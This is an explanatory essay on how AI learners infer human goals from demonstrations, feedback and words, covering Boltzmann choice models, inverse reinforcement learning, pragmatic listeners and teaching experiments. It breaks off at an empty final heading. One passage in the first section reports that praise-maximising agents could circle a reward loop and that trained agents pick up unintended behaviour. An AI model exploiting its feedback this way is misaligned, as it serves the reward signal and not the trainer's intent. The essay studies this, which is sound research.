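# Decision-theoretic models of human communication for AI systems that learn from teachers and users

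## What does it mean to treat a human signal as a choice?

Decision-theoretic models of human communication describe how people choose what to show or tell a machine, so that the machine can infer what they want from the choice. The models draw on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward), the psychology of teaching and the economics of choice. The learner is the AI system that makes this inference, such as a robot arm, a route planner or a chatbot. A signal is anything a person does that the learner treats as evidence of what the person wants, such as demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm aside, typing a sentence, picking the better of two answers from a language model or reaching for the off switch.

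The learner needs a model of the person because the same signal can have different explanations. Someone who walks round a lawn may be obeying a rule or showing it to a newcomer, or may just have felt like taking the pavement.

### Why designers let systems learn the goal

For some tasks, a programmer can write the goal in one line. A chess program gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and it can learn to beat the best human players by playing against itself, using only that score. The score is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or course of action a number for how good it is by a person's standards.

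Chores are harder to score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, borrows the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is hard to say how many points a robot should lose for a streak on the table or a dry patch in the egg. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) makes the same point about driving. A good driver trades off many things at once, such as speed and caution, and would struggle to say how much weight each one gets.

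Designers easily misstate objectives, so they try to infer the reward function from people's behaviour instead. Milli and Dragan (2019) give this as the motive for the whole line of work in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, but they warn that a designer who learns the objective from people now has to specify how people behave, which may be at least as hard.

Most of these tasks take several steps, and a useful step can look pointless by itself. The standard description is a sequential decision problem, which the technical literature calls a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open in each state, the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state, and a reward for each action in each state. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, explain the idea with honey and bees. Eating honey is rewarding and a sting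 is the reverse. Opening a jar is neither, yet it is worth doing because of what comes next. That forward-looking worth is the action's value:

value of an action = reward now + γ × expected value of the best that can follow

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If eating the honey is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, opening the jar is worth 9. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state, and an optimal policy always picks the action with the highest value.

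### Three ways to take the word "good"

Suppose a person watches the learner do something and says "good". The learner can treat the word as reward itself and try to collect as much of it as possible. Psychologists tried to explain child-rearing this way in the 1950s and 1960s, and computer scientists later built machines on the same principle.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people praise and scold in a way that a reward-maximising machine could use. Thirty-nine online participants trained animated dogs to reach a house by a path without trampling the garden. They judged isolated steps from all over the grid on a scale that ran from a mild shock, through "bad dog", doing nothing and "good dog", to treats, and the researchers coded the answers from −1 to +1. For 36 of the 39, the feedback had a positive total over a six-step loop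 up the path and back through the garden, with an average gain of 1.20 per lap, so a dog that maximised praise could keep circling instead of going to the house. The participants thought dogs could look far enough ahead to notice this, as 92% said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all.

The effect was weaker when people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The loop still earned a net positive reward from 24 of the 37 people, and their rewards shrank as the dog improved, which looks like weaning. These dogs also followed a script, so no real learner could exploit the loop. But *Social is special* reports similar trouble when people use praise and punishment to train real reward-maximising agents. The agents often unlearn what they had learned, or pick up behaviour that the trainers never intended and fail to notice.

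A second option is to treat "good" as evidence the speaker gave unintentionally. A cook who tastes the soup and murmurs "good" isn't talking to anyone, but a kitchen robot that overhears can learn something about how salty the cook likes it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call this leaked information, and many of their examples involve no speech. If shoes are lined up neatly at the entrance, somebody took the trouble to arrange them. If a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet is pristine, people must have been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

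The person may instead have said "good" to teach the learner. Then it means roughly "that was the right thing to do there", and the learner should keep doing it after the praise stops. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues imagine a writer called Allen whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates and the mentor stops reading his work, he keeps writing that way. Someone who wanted only the praise would have no reason to continue. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built two learning algorithms on this view. Both treat feedback as a discrete message whose meaning depends on the behaviour the trainer wants and on the trainer's teaching strategy, so even a lack of feedback can be informative.

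The dog experiment fits the message view better than the reward view, though imperfectly. Seventeen of the 39 participants praised correct steps and scolded wrong ones. Another 17 praised the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A learner that took every "good dog" to mean "correct step" would conclude from the second group that both directions were correct. To interpret a message, the learner therefore needs to know what kind of sender it has.

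Whether "good" is leaked evidence or a deliberate message, it is informative because the person could have done something else, such as saying "no", saying nothing or reaching for the salt. The reward view leaves out these alternatives. Treating a signal as a choice means asking which wants would have led a person to this option over the others.

### From the choice back to the reward function

For this a learner needs some candidate reward functions, a prior belief in each of them, and an estimate of how likely a person with each one would be to make the choice. Bayes' rule combines them:

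belief in *r* after the choice ∝ probability of the choice if *r* is right × belief in *r* before

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The hard part is the probability of the choice. If the learner assumed that people always pick the best option, a single slip would rule out the true reward function for good. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann choice model, in which better options are likelier but mistakes occur:

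P(the person picks *c*) = exp(β × value of *c*) ÷ sum of exp(β × value of *c′*) over all the options *c′*

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a robot is putting away mugs and its owner can point to the shelf or the cupboard, one of which is worth 1 more than the other. At β = 0, the owner points at random. The owner points to the better place 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. A robot that starts out undecided and sees the owner point to the shelf will then be 73% or 95% confident that the shelf is better, depending on which β it assumes. At β = 1, a second independent point to the shelf raises its confidence to 88%. As β grows without limit, the choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward function, which must rank the chosen option at least as high as every other.

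Only the product of β and value enters the formula, so a person with strong preferences who often chooses wrongly can produce the same pattern of choices as a person with weak preferences who chooses more reliably.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model for a person who settles, on average, for a result within some margin of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the model has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond the description itself. A wider margin gives a lower β. Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. As Rawat and Rust explain, the people in economists' models always pick the best option, but for reasons that the observer partly cannot see, so the choices only look random from outside. (In Rawat and Rust's notation, β is the discount factor, and a parameter σ plays the part of 1/β.) Both explanations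 fit the same data, but they call for different responses. A helpful machine should do what the person meant to do if an odd choice was a slip, but leave the choice alone if the person had a hidden reason for it.

Inverse reinforcement learning treats a whole course of action, such as a drive across town, as the choice. It infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, assuming that they are pursuing that reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour. A Bayesian version in 2007 put a prior over reward functions and used the Boltzmann formula to allow for mistakes.

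A designer could instead have the system copy what people do, but copying gives little guidance in situations nobody has demonstrated. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The largest published use of inferring rewards from behavior that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

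The inference is still ambiguous. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward function that is 0 everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Rawat and Rust describe a subtler family of reward functions, built by assigning an arbitrary number to every state. Each action's reward then gains the discounted expected number of the next state and loses the number of the current state. These adjustments cancel out over a sequence of actions, so behaviour stays the same. But if the effects of actions change, the original and adjusted reward functions can make different behaviour optimal, and the original data cannot show which one the person had.

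*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adds that a learner can't determine the reward from behaviour unless it assumes a correct link from reward to behaviour. A man who always takes the stairs may like stairs and plan well, or he may prefer the lift and plan very badly. The learner therefore needs a model of the person before it can interpret his behaviour, and different models can lead to different beliefs from the same observation.

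### A walk across the park

Milli and Dragan give an example small enough to work through by hand. A person crosses a park while the learner observes. The learner assumes that pavement is always fine and must infer whether grass is fine too. Suppose it initially assigns a 50% probability to grass being fine, and the person takes the pavement.

A literal human simply pursues the goal and does not adapt the behaviour to what the learner will infer. If grass is fine, both routes are equally good to this person, who picks each of them half the time. If grass is off limits, the person always takes the pavement. (This is a Boltzmann chooser with a very high β. With an occasional slip onto forbidden grass the numbers below would shift a little.) A literal learner interprets signals as if they came from a literal human, so after seeing pavement its belief that grass is fine is

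(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

A pedagogic human chooses behaviour partly for what it will teach the learner. If grass is fine, this person always walks on it, because pavement would leave the learner in doubt. A pragmatic learner, which Milli and Dragan call a pedagogic robot, interprets signals as if they came from a pedagogic human. It reasons that a teacher who was free to use the grass would have done so, and the same sum gives

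(1/2 × 0) ÷ (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1) = 0

| Model of the person | Chance of pavement if grass is fine | Chance of pavement if grass is off limits | Belief that grass is fine, after pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pedagogic human | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the person had walked on the grass, both learners would have been certain that grass is fine. Their conclusions differ only when the person walks on the pavement. The literal learner treats the walk as evidence the person gave unintentionally, while the pragmatic learner treats it as a message and so also considers the route the person didn't take.

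The teacher in the park is a perfect one. Milli and Dragan also give a milder definition, in which the person picks each demonstration with a probability proportional to how strongly a literal learner would then believe the truth. If grass is fine, walking on it would raise the literal learner's belief that it is fine to 1, and walking on pavement would leave that belief at 1/3, so the person walks on the grass three times in four. A learner that expects this milder teacher ends up with a belief of 1/5 after seeing the person walk on pavement. A person who has that learner in mind walks on the grass five times in six, and a learner that expects this person ends up at 1/7 after seeing pavement. Further rounds of the same reasoning lower the belief to 1/9, then 1/11, and so on towards 0, which a learner that expects the perfect teacher reaches immediately.

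## How does a listener reason back from a message to what the speaker meant?

The pragmatic learner in the park drew a conclusion from the route the person didn't take. Listeners often draw conclusions from what a speaker didn't say. A guest who hears that some of the biscuits are fresh suspects that the others are stale, although the sentence would still be true if all of them were fresh. Philosophers of language described this reasoning in the 1960s, and cognitive scientists later turned it into a calculation that a machine can carry out.

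### What speakers leave unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice separated what a sentence means from what a speaker means by using it. In one of his examples, a driver says he is low on petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a station around the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks it is open, even though this doesn't follow logically. Grice called such a conclusion a conversational implicature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, for instance by adding "but I don't know whether it is open", which is impossible with a logical consequence.

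The driver's inference only works if the passer-by is trying to help. Grice stated this assumption as the Cooperative Principle, that speakers should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He placed four groups of maxims under it. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), try to say what is true (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). The maxims can conflict. For example, someone who only half remembers where the station is has to choose between a vague answer and a specific one they don't have enough evidence for.

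Grice also explained what makes something a message. Suppose an oncoming driver flashes her headlights at you at night. She intends you to believe that your lights are off, to recognise that intention, and to believe her partly because you recognise it. People can convey such intentions with gestures and grunts as well as with words. The neat row of shoes at the entrance, which Jeon and colleagues counted as leaked information, conveys no such intentions, so it is not a message in Grice's sense.

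Some critics think the maxims are too loosely worded to explain many of the implicatures that people draw. Others, including Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, would derive them from the more general principles of relevance theory. People also understand most sentences immediately, without consciously reasoning this way. The first complaint matters most for someone building a learner, because an instruction to be "as informative as is required" gives no number to put into Bayes' rule.

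### Lanterns in a church steeple

Grice's driver already knew what "station" and "corner" meant. The American philosopher David Lewis asked how signals get such meanings, since people without a language can't discuss which one to adopt. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) recount in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that Lewis began with simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code from the American Revolution. According to the NetLogo Models Library's *Signaling Game*, the custodian of the Old North church was to hang two lanterns in the steeple if the British came by sea, one if they came by land, and none if they weren't coming.

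Lewis treated this as a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees the state of the world and picks a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and picks an action. Each state has one correct action, and both players want the receiver to take it. The lantern code works because the custodian's rule for hanging lanterns fits the patriots' rule for reacting to them, not because two lanterns look like a fleet. Neither side can do better by changing only its own rule, so the two rules form a Nash equilibrium.

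The code would work just as well with the numbers swapped. Three states and three signals allow six perfect codes. Some equilibria convey nothing. If the custodian hangs one lantern every night whatever happens, the patriots have no reason to look at the steeple, and if they never look, he has no reason to change his habit. Other codes are partly informative, separating some states and lumping others together. Dassiou and Glycopantis (2013), in *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games*, analyzed Lewis's game as a decision tree and likewise found several equilibria.

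Lewis defined a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), his analysis requires that everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and would have conformed to some alternative if the others had. These facts must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. A learner and a stranger who have just met can hardly satisfy that last condition, and some philosophers doubt that ordinary conventions require it.

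### Three steps from a word to an object

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, took the meanings of words as given, as Lewis's conventions would supply them, and calculated what a Gricean listener should infer beyond those meanings. Their model is the original version of rational speech act theory.

Imagine a blue square, a blue circle and a green square on a table. A speaker has one of them in mind and may say just one of the words "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". The speaker says "blue".

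The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, who assumes only that the word is true. Two objects are blue, so this listener gives each a probability of 1/2.

The second step is a speaker who picks words by their effect on the literal listener. A word is worth more to this speaker the more probability it gives to the intended object, and less the more effort it takes to say:

value of a word = log(literal listener's belief in the intended object) − cost of the word

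The speaker then follows the Boltzmann choice model, with α as the rationality parameter. Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and assumed that all words take the same effort to say. The model's exponential and logarithm then cancel, so the speaker picks each word in proportion to the belief in the right object that it would give the literal listener. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" would each give a belief of 1/2, so the speaker says each half the time. For the blue circle, "circle" would give a belief of 1 and "blue" a belief of 1/2, so the speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third.

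The third step is the pragmatic listener, who applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. If all three objects were equally likely beforehand, the belief in the blue square after "blue" is

(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5

| | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chance that the speaker says "blue" for this object | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
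| Pragmatic listener's belief after "blue" | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener favors the square because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available. The more reliably speakers choose the better word, the more strongly the listener favors the square. At α = 4, a speaker who meant the circle would say "blue" only one time in 17, so the listener's belief in the square would rise to 17/19, or 89%. The listener's conclusion also depends on their prior belief. If the two people had just been talking about the circle, and the listener thought it three times as likely as the square beforehand, then at α = 1 the listener would give the circle a probability of 2/3 after hearing "blue".

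Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people in the United States, recruited online. Each person saw three objects and spread bets adding up to 100. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another 263 read that a speaker had used a particular word, and bet on the object. The remaining 276 knew only that the speaker had used a word they didn't understand, so their bets measured how much each object stood out by itself, which the model uses as the prior.

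The speaker group's average bets had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's predictions. The listeners' bets had a correlation of only 0.19 with the prior alone, but 0.99 once Frank and Goodman combined the prior with the model of the speaker. Some of that fit came from easy cases, because any sensible model would predict that "green" rules out a blue circle. When Frank and Goodman left out the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was 0.87.

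These are averages over many people who each answered once. An average bet of 60 on the square could come from listeners who all bet 60, or from a group in which six in ten were sure of the square and the rest of the circle. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a population of listeners but weaker evidence about any one of them, and a household robot usually has to deal with one person.

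### Examples from a teacher

The same reasoning applies when the message is an example. Most machine learning treats training examples as random draws from the world. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan and Zhu, 2023) compares such a learner to a scientist who has to wait for apples to fall from trees. A pupil is better off because a teacher picks helpful examples.

The psychologists Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman modelled the pupil's side of this in 2008, and they published a longer account with Thomas Griffiths in 2014. Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011), in *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, give the model as two equations:

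learner's belief in *h* after example *d* ∝ P(teacher shows *d* if *h* is true) × prior belief in *h*

P(teacher shows *d* if *h* is true) ∝ (learner's belief in *h* after *d*)^α

Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who thinks the examples are random, work out what a teacher would show that learner, update the learner to expect that teacher, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The milder teacher in the park came from the first round of this procedure with α = 1. Frank and Goodman's listener also stops after one round.

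This repeated update is called cooperative inference, and more rounds don't always make the learner certain. If the three objects are equally likely, further rounds raise the pragmatic listener's belief in the blue square from 3/5 to 7/11, then to 15/23, and finally towards 2/3. In the park, the same procedure drove the belief that grass is fine to 0. The results differ because the park has two signals for two possibilities, so each possibility can end up with its own signal, while the table has four words for three objects. At α = 1, the rounds settle where speakers use all four words equally often, so they still sometimes use "blue" for each of the two blue objects.

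An older mathematical result explains why the numbers settle. If both sides start with equal priors and α is 1, each round rescales every row of a table of numbers to add up to 1, then does the same to every column. The mathematician Richard Sinkhorn proved in 1964 that this process converges for any square table of positive numbers. It also converges when some entries are 0, as long as each hypothesis can be matched with a different example that fits it. The proof doesn't establish whether real teachers and pupils go through these rounds. Yuan and Zhu also point out that work on recursive cooperative inference has been limited to small, finite sets of hypotheses and examples, but a person's possible wishes don't form such a set.

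When the rounds of reasoning do lead to certainty, a single example can convey a lot. Yuan (2022), in a dissertation also called *Communicative Learning*, describes a teacher who wants to convey the set {4, 5} by naming one number. The number 5 also belongs to another candidate set, so a literal learner would remain unsure. But a helpful teacher would have named 6 for that other set, because 6 is in no other candidate set, and a learner who realises this can infer that 5 means {4, 5}. When Yuan trained pairs of artificial agents to play games like this, they first learned to use unique identifiers such as 6, and then to rule out sets whose identifier hadn't appeared. Only 3% of the games with number sets and 0.02% of those with 3D objects required a further step of reasoning, so the agents had little incentive to learn it.

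### Accurate beliefs or good results

In Frank and Goodman's model, the speaker wants the listener to believe the right thing, but a speaker may care more about what the listener does next. Robert van Rooij and Anton Benz, who apply game theory to language, measure a message's value by how much it improves the listener's decision.

Giving a listener accurate beliefs and helping her act well often call for the same words, but not always. Suppose a train leaves at 8:58 and your friend always arrives five minutes late. If you tell her the true time, she misses the train. She would catch it if you said 8:50, but that false belief would mislead her if she also used it to work out when she'll arrive at the other end.

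The difference also matters when everyone tells the truth. Suppose the speaker needs a paperweight, and either blue object would do. A speaker who cares about accuracy and is thinking of the circle still prefers "circle" to "blue", but one who cares only about getting a paperweight has no reason to be so precise. A listener who wrongly assumes that the speaker cares about accuracy will treat "blue" as stronger evidence for the square than it is.

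Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) built this change into the teaching model in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths's teacher tries to raise the learner's belief in the correct hypothesis, whereas the person in Fisac and colleagues' model wants the human and the robot to do well together, and teaches only to the extent that this makes the robot a better helper. In the park example, this weakens the pragmatic learner's inference. If the robot will never cross the park itself, a person who cares only about results gains nothing by demonstrating that grass is fine, so taking the pavement is again only weak evidence about the grass.

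Being informative can also mean more work for the listener. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to lay out keys for a stranger who wanted fruit from behind a locked door. The keys looked identical, and only the person placing them knew which door each one opened. The researchers modeled a literal designer, who puts each key wherever it gives the stranger the shortest walk, and a pragmatic designer, who weighs the walk against what the key's position will suggest. People's placements correlated at 0.95 with the pragmatic model and 0.32 with the literal one. In one room, the tray with the shortest walk was equally far from both doors, while a tray with a slightly longer walk hinted at the right door. Neither the participants nor the pragmatic model clearly favored one tray.

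Another 50 people then looked at the finished rooms, knowing that someone had arranged them to be helpful, and rated which door each key opened. A literal model that used only distance had a correlation of 0.91 with their ratings, and the pragmatic model raised this to 0.95. Most of the cases that separated the models were ties, where a key lay equally far from two doors. The literal model gave both doors even odds, but people favoured the door for which the designer had no better tray. The researchers tuned the models' parameters to fit their data, so the correlations somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. In one layout, some designers also acted more like the literal model than the pragmatic one.

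### When several codes work equally well

A speaker and listener who cooperate may still use different codes. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Pressing the button that matches the object's color seems the obvious code, but the reverse code can also work. If the person believes that the robot will fetch the red object after a blue press, they should press blue to ask for red, and a robot that expects this should fetch the red object. Both codes are equilibria, so the robot can't work out which one the person is using just by calculating more carefully.

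Real people usually converge on whichever solution stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. The recursive model needs a similar starting hint. Suppose the listener begins with a 60% belief that a blue press means the blue object, and the same for red. At α = 2, a speaker who reasons about this listener presses the matching button 69% of the time. This rises to 84% in the next round and 96% in the one after, so a slight initial bias becomes a reliable code. A starting belief of 40% would lead to the reversed code just as quickly, and a belief of 50% would never change. At α = 1, the original 60% would stay at 60%.

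In rational speech act theory, the literal listener starts with the conventional meanings of words such as "blue". A push on a robot's arm has no such agreed meaning. It may mean "move that way", "stop" or "stay further from the vase", and the learner has to get its starting interpretation from somewhere other than the game itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman argue that codes can be more or less arbitrary, depending on how likely they are to emerge and then persist. By that measure, using blue to mean blue is less arbitrary than using blue to mean red, and a designer could reasonably build in the first code.

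Warner and colleagues watched pairs of students develop such habits without talking. In their game, a row of three tiles hid a boat one, two or three tiles long. An informant revealed two tiles, and a learner bet on whether the third showed boat or water. For a boat of two tiles, each of the three possible displays was ambiguous to a literal learner. At first, only 3 of the 15 informants who were trying to help made the same choice each time they had such a boat. By the end 12 of them did, and their partners guessed these boats more accurately as the game went on. A learner who reasoned about why the informant chose a display wouldn't have needed the habit. Any other boat that fitted the display could have been identified by a different one, which a helpful informant would have chosen instead.

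### Speakers with other aims

Everything so far assumes that the speaker wants the listener to succeed. Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing, commit nobody to anything and can't be checked. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

Suppose a patient's pain can be anywhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The doctor wants to give a dose that matches the pain, and the patient wants 0.1 more than that. If the doctor believed every report, patients would add 0.1 to theirs. A doctor who knew this would subtract 0.1, and patients would then add 0.2. They can't settle on a code that uses exact numbers, but they can settle on a coarser one. Patients below 0.3 say "mild" and the rest say "severe", and the doctor gives each group the dose that matches its average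 pain, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A patient at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two doses, so either word suits this patient equally well. Patients below 0.3 prefer the lower dose and those above it prefer the higher one, so nobody has a reason to lie.

The closer the two sides' interests are, the more precise the patient's messages can be. A third word could carry information if the patient wanted less than 1/12 extra, but no word could if the patient wanted 1/4 extra or more. Even when interests are close, there is also an equilibrium in which patients' words carry no information and the doctor ignores them.

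An informant can also mislead using only true evidence. Warner and colleagues model this by making α negative in the teaching equations, so that the informant prefers examples that lower the learner's belief in the truth. For example, revealing both ends of a three-tile boat identifies it, because no other boat covers both. Revealing one end and the middle leaves open that the boat is only two tiles long. A learner who sees this and knows the informant is helpful should guess that the third tile is water, because a helpful informant with a long boat would have shown both ends. If the informant is trying to mislead, boat is the better guess. Starting from a learner who thinks the tiles are random, one round of the model gives a 43% chance of boat with a helpful informant and 55% with a misleading one.

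In the first experiment, 64 students played 48 rounds in pairs, and the learners knew which kind of informant they had. With a three-tile boat, helpful informants showed both ends 98% of the time, while misleading informants hid an end 99% of the time. Learners guessed right 87% of the time with helpful informants and 51% of the time with misleading ones, which is about chance. They also read the ambiguous displays differently in the two conditions, in the direction the model predicted.

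In a second experiment, the learners didn't know their partner's aim. They still guessed right 80% of the time with helpful informants and 46% with misleading ones. On a scale from −10 (extremely deceptive) to 10 (extremely helpful), they rated the helpful informants 3.94 on average and the misleading ones −2.47. They could have inferred a partner's aim by Bayes' rule. Given how informants behaved in the first experiment, a learner who starts undecided and discovers that a partner hid the end of a three-tile boat should be 98% sure that the partner is misleading. But the researchers excluded about a third of the pairs, mostly because the learner had made too many mistakes on displays that allowed only one answer. The results therefore describe learners who could handle the task without knowing their partner's aim.

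A learner that works out what its informant is trying to do can learn even from a hostile one. Yuan compared a learner that took the teacher's examples at face value with one that modelled how the teacher picked them. When the teacher was adversarial, the learner that modelled the teacher still learned efficiently, while the other could no longer learn effectively.

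## Do people really teach differently from how they act?

A pedagogic human would walk on the grass just to show that it is allowed. Whether real people do such things matters when building a learner, because a learner designed to treat demonstrations as teaching will draw stronger conclusions from them than one that isn't. People seem to do something similar when they cook. Someone making chicken for dinner washes her hands after touching the raw meat, but if a beginner is watching, she may make a point of washing them thoroughly where the beginner can see. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) expressed this difference as a formula and tested it on people.

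### A demonstrator who thinks about the watcher

The calculation starts with a person who is only doing the task. This person follows the Boltzmann choice model at every step, so the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. An imaginary observer interprets the path as a literal learner would, starting with equal belief in every reward function. A person who is showing the task picks a path by what this observer would conclude, as in the earlier model of a teacher who picks examples:

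P(showing path *j* if *R* is right) = (observer's belief in *R* after *j*)^α ÷ sum of (observer's belief in *R* after *j′*)^α over all candidate paths *j′*

At α = 1 this is the milder teacher from the park, and a higher α means a more reliable teacher.

The formula has no term for time or effort. The researchers limit the length of the candidate paths and leave out very improbable ones, but within those limits a long path is as good as a short one that convinces the observer equally well. The model therefore predicts that people who are showing will make detours when extra steps take little time or effort, and may go back and forth over the same spot.

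Ho and colleagues prove that some routes to a goal are better evidence of that goal than others, even though all of them reach it. For example, suppose a woman stands in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three squares wide and two high, with a goal in each top corner. She can reach the left goal by going left and then up, or up and then left, but going up first would also make sense if she wanted the right goal. If people take a wrong step one time in ten, and choose evenly among equally right or equally wrong steps, an observer will be 97.6% sure of the left goal if she goes left first and 94.7% sure if she goes up first. The gap is small because most of the evidence comes from her arriving at the goal. At α = 1 she would use the two routes almost equally often, and even at α = 20 she would go left first only 64% of the time.

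### The more telling route

Sixty people recruited online played on a larger grid with three possible goals. The researchers dropped one player because of missing data. Players first had to find the reward without knowing where it was, and were then told its location. After that, some earned a bonus for reaching it, while the others earned a bonus that depended on a partner who would see their moves but wouldn't know where the reward was.

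Players could reach one goal by going all the way right and then up, or by going up first. Going up first revealed more about which goal they were heading for, because the route to the goal in the lower right corner also begins by going right. The researchers counted how often players took the more revealing route to this goal and to one other, with three trials for each. The average was 1.82 out of 3 for people who were showing and 1.05 for people who were doing. A gap at least this large, relative to the variation within the groups, would occur less than once in a thousand experiments if the instructions made no difference (F(1,57) = 16.17).

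People took the informative route on 61% of these trials when they were teaching, compared with 35% when they weren't. The effect is clear, but a learner that expected perfect teaching would still be wrong on about four in ten demonstrations.

The model predicted no difference for the goal in the lower right corner, but people who were showing the task swerved more on their way to it than people who were only doing it. They changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 out of three trials for that goal, compared with 0.26 for people who were only doing the task. A zigzag is the closest path to a straight diagonal line on a grid, so they may have been trying to point at the goal. The researchers tested for the swerving only after noticing it in the data, so it is weaker evidence than a result they had predicted.

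### Detours across coloured tiles

An efficient walk to a goal reveals the goal but can leave a lot else hidden. In a second experiment, white tiles were always safe and a yellow tile ended the round with a gain of 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. Another 60 people took part, and the researchers dropped two for missing data. Everyone played under all eight reward functions, discovering the penalties as they went and then using what they had learned on a new grid. The researchers then split them into two groups and told them which colours were safe. One group played for points, at 2 cents each. The other also played for points, but knew that someone else would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that the watcher's points would be added to their own bonus.

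People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those demonstrating it wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth where two safe colours met.

| Average for each group | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
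| Share of visits that were to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |

All three differences were statistically significant, although the standard errors reported for the returns imply a stronger result than the reported test does. The groups won about the same number of points, so the teachers lost little except time by taking detours.

Stepping back and forth works on a literal learner, odd as it looks, because the learner counts every step as a new choice. Suppose an orange tile and a white tile lead equally well to the goal. If orange is safe, the person steps on it half the time. If stepping on it loses her 2 points, she does so only 12% of the time at β = 1. A learner that starts at 50% will assign an 81% probability to orange being safe after one step onto it, 95% after two and 99% after three.

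The formula for showing fitted the showing group's behavior better than a model of ordinary planning did, even when the researchers let the planner act more randomly. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain the loops. But the best value of α was 1 for five of the reward functions and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three, so the experiment doesn't give designers a single value to use.

Ho and colleagues also gave the walks to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts a weight for each colour to make the observed walk as probable as possible. Although the algorithm assumes that the walker is only doing the task, its weights came closer to the true ones when the walker had been showing. The researchers present the size of this gain only in a chart, without a statistical test. An improvement makes sense, because their model of showing picks paths that would convince a literal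 observer. Researchers later reused these walks to compare literal learners with pragmatic ones. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues developed a further account of how people plan and interpret communicative demonstrations.

The game made teaching unusually easy. The players had tried all eight reward functions, so they knew exactly what a watcher might be unsure about, while the owner of a new household robot may have no idea what it has already learned. Players lost no points for extra steps, but few people would carry a hot pan around the kitchen an extra time to teach a robot. The demonstrator and watcher also saw the same colours. According to *Show or Tell?* (2020), demonstrations are more reliable than words when people perceive a scene differently, but less likely to convey nuance.

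The instruction to teach may be the least artificial part of these experiments. Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues, in *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning*, expect explicit teaching to be the most common way for people to pass tasks on to machines. Outside a grid, teachers can also slow down, point, exaggerate or look at what matters, which shows the learner that a demonstration is meant for it. Even without such cues, people consider what a demonstrator could have done instead. Thomaz and colleagues describe an experiment in which children watched an adult turn on a light with her head. The children used their hands if her arms had been covered, but used their heads if her arms had been free, as though she must have had a reason for not using her hands.

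### Why praise can send a learner in circles

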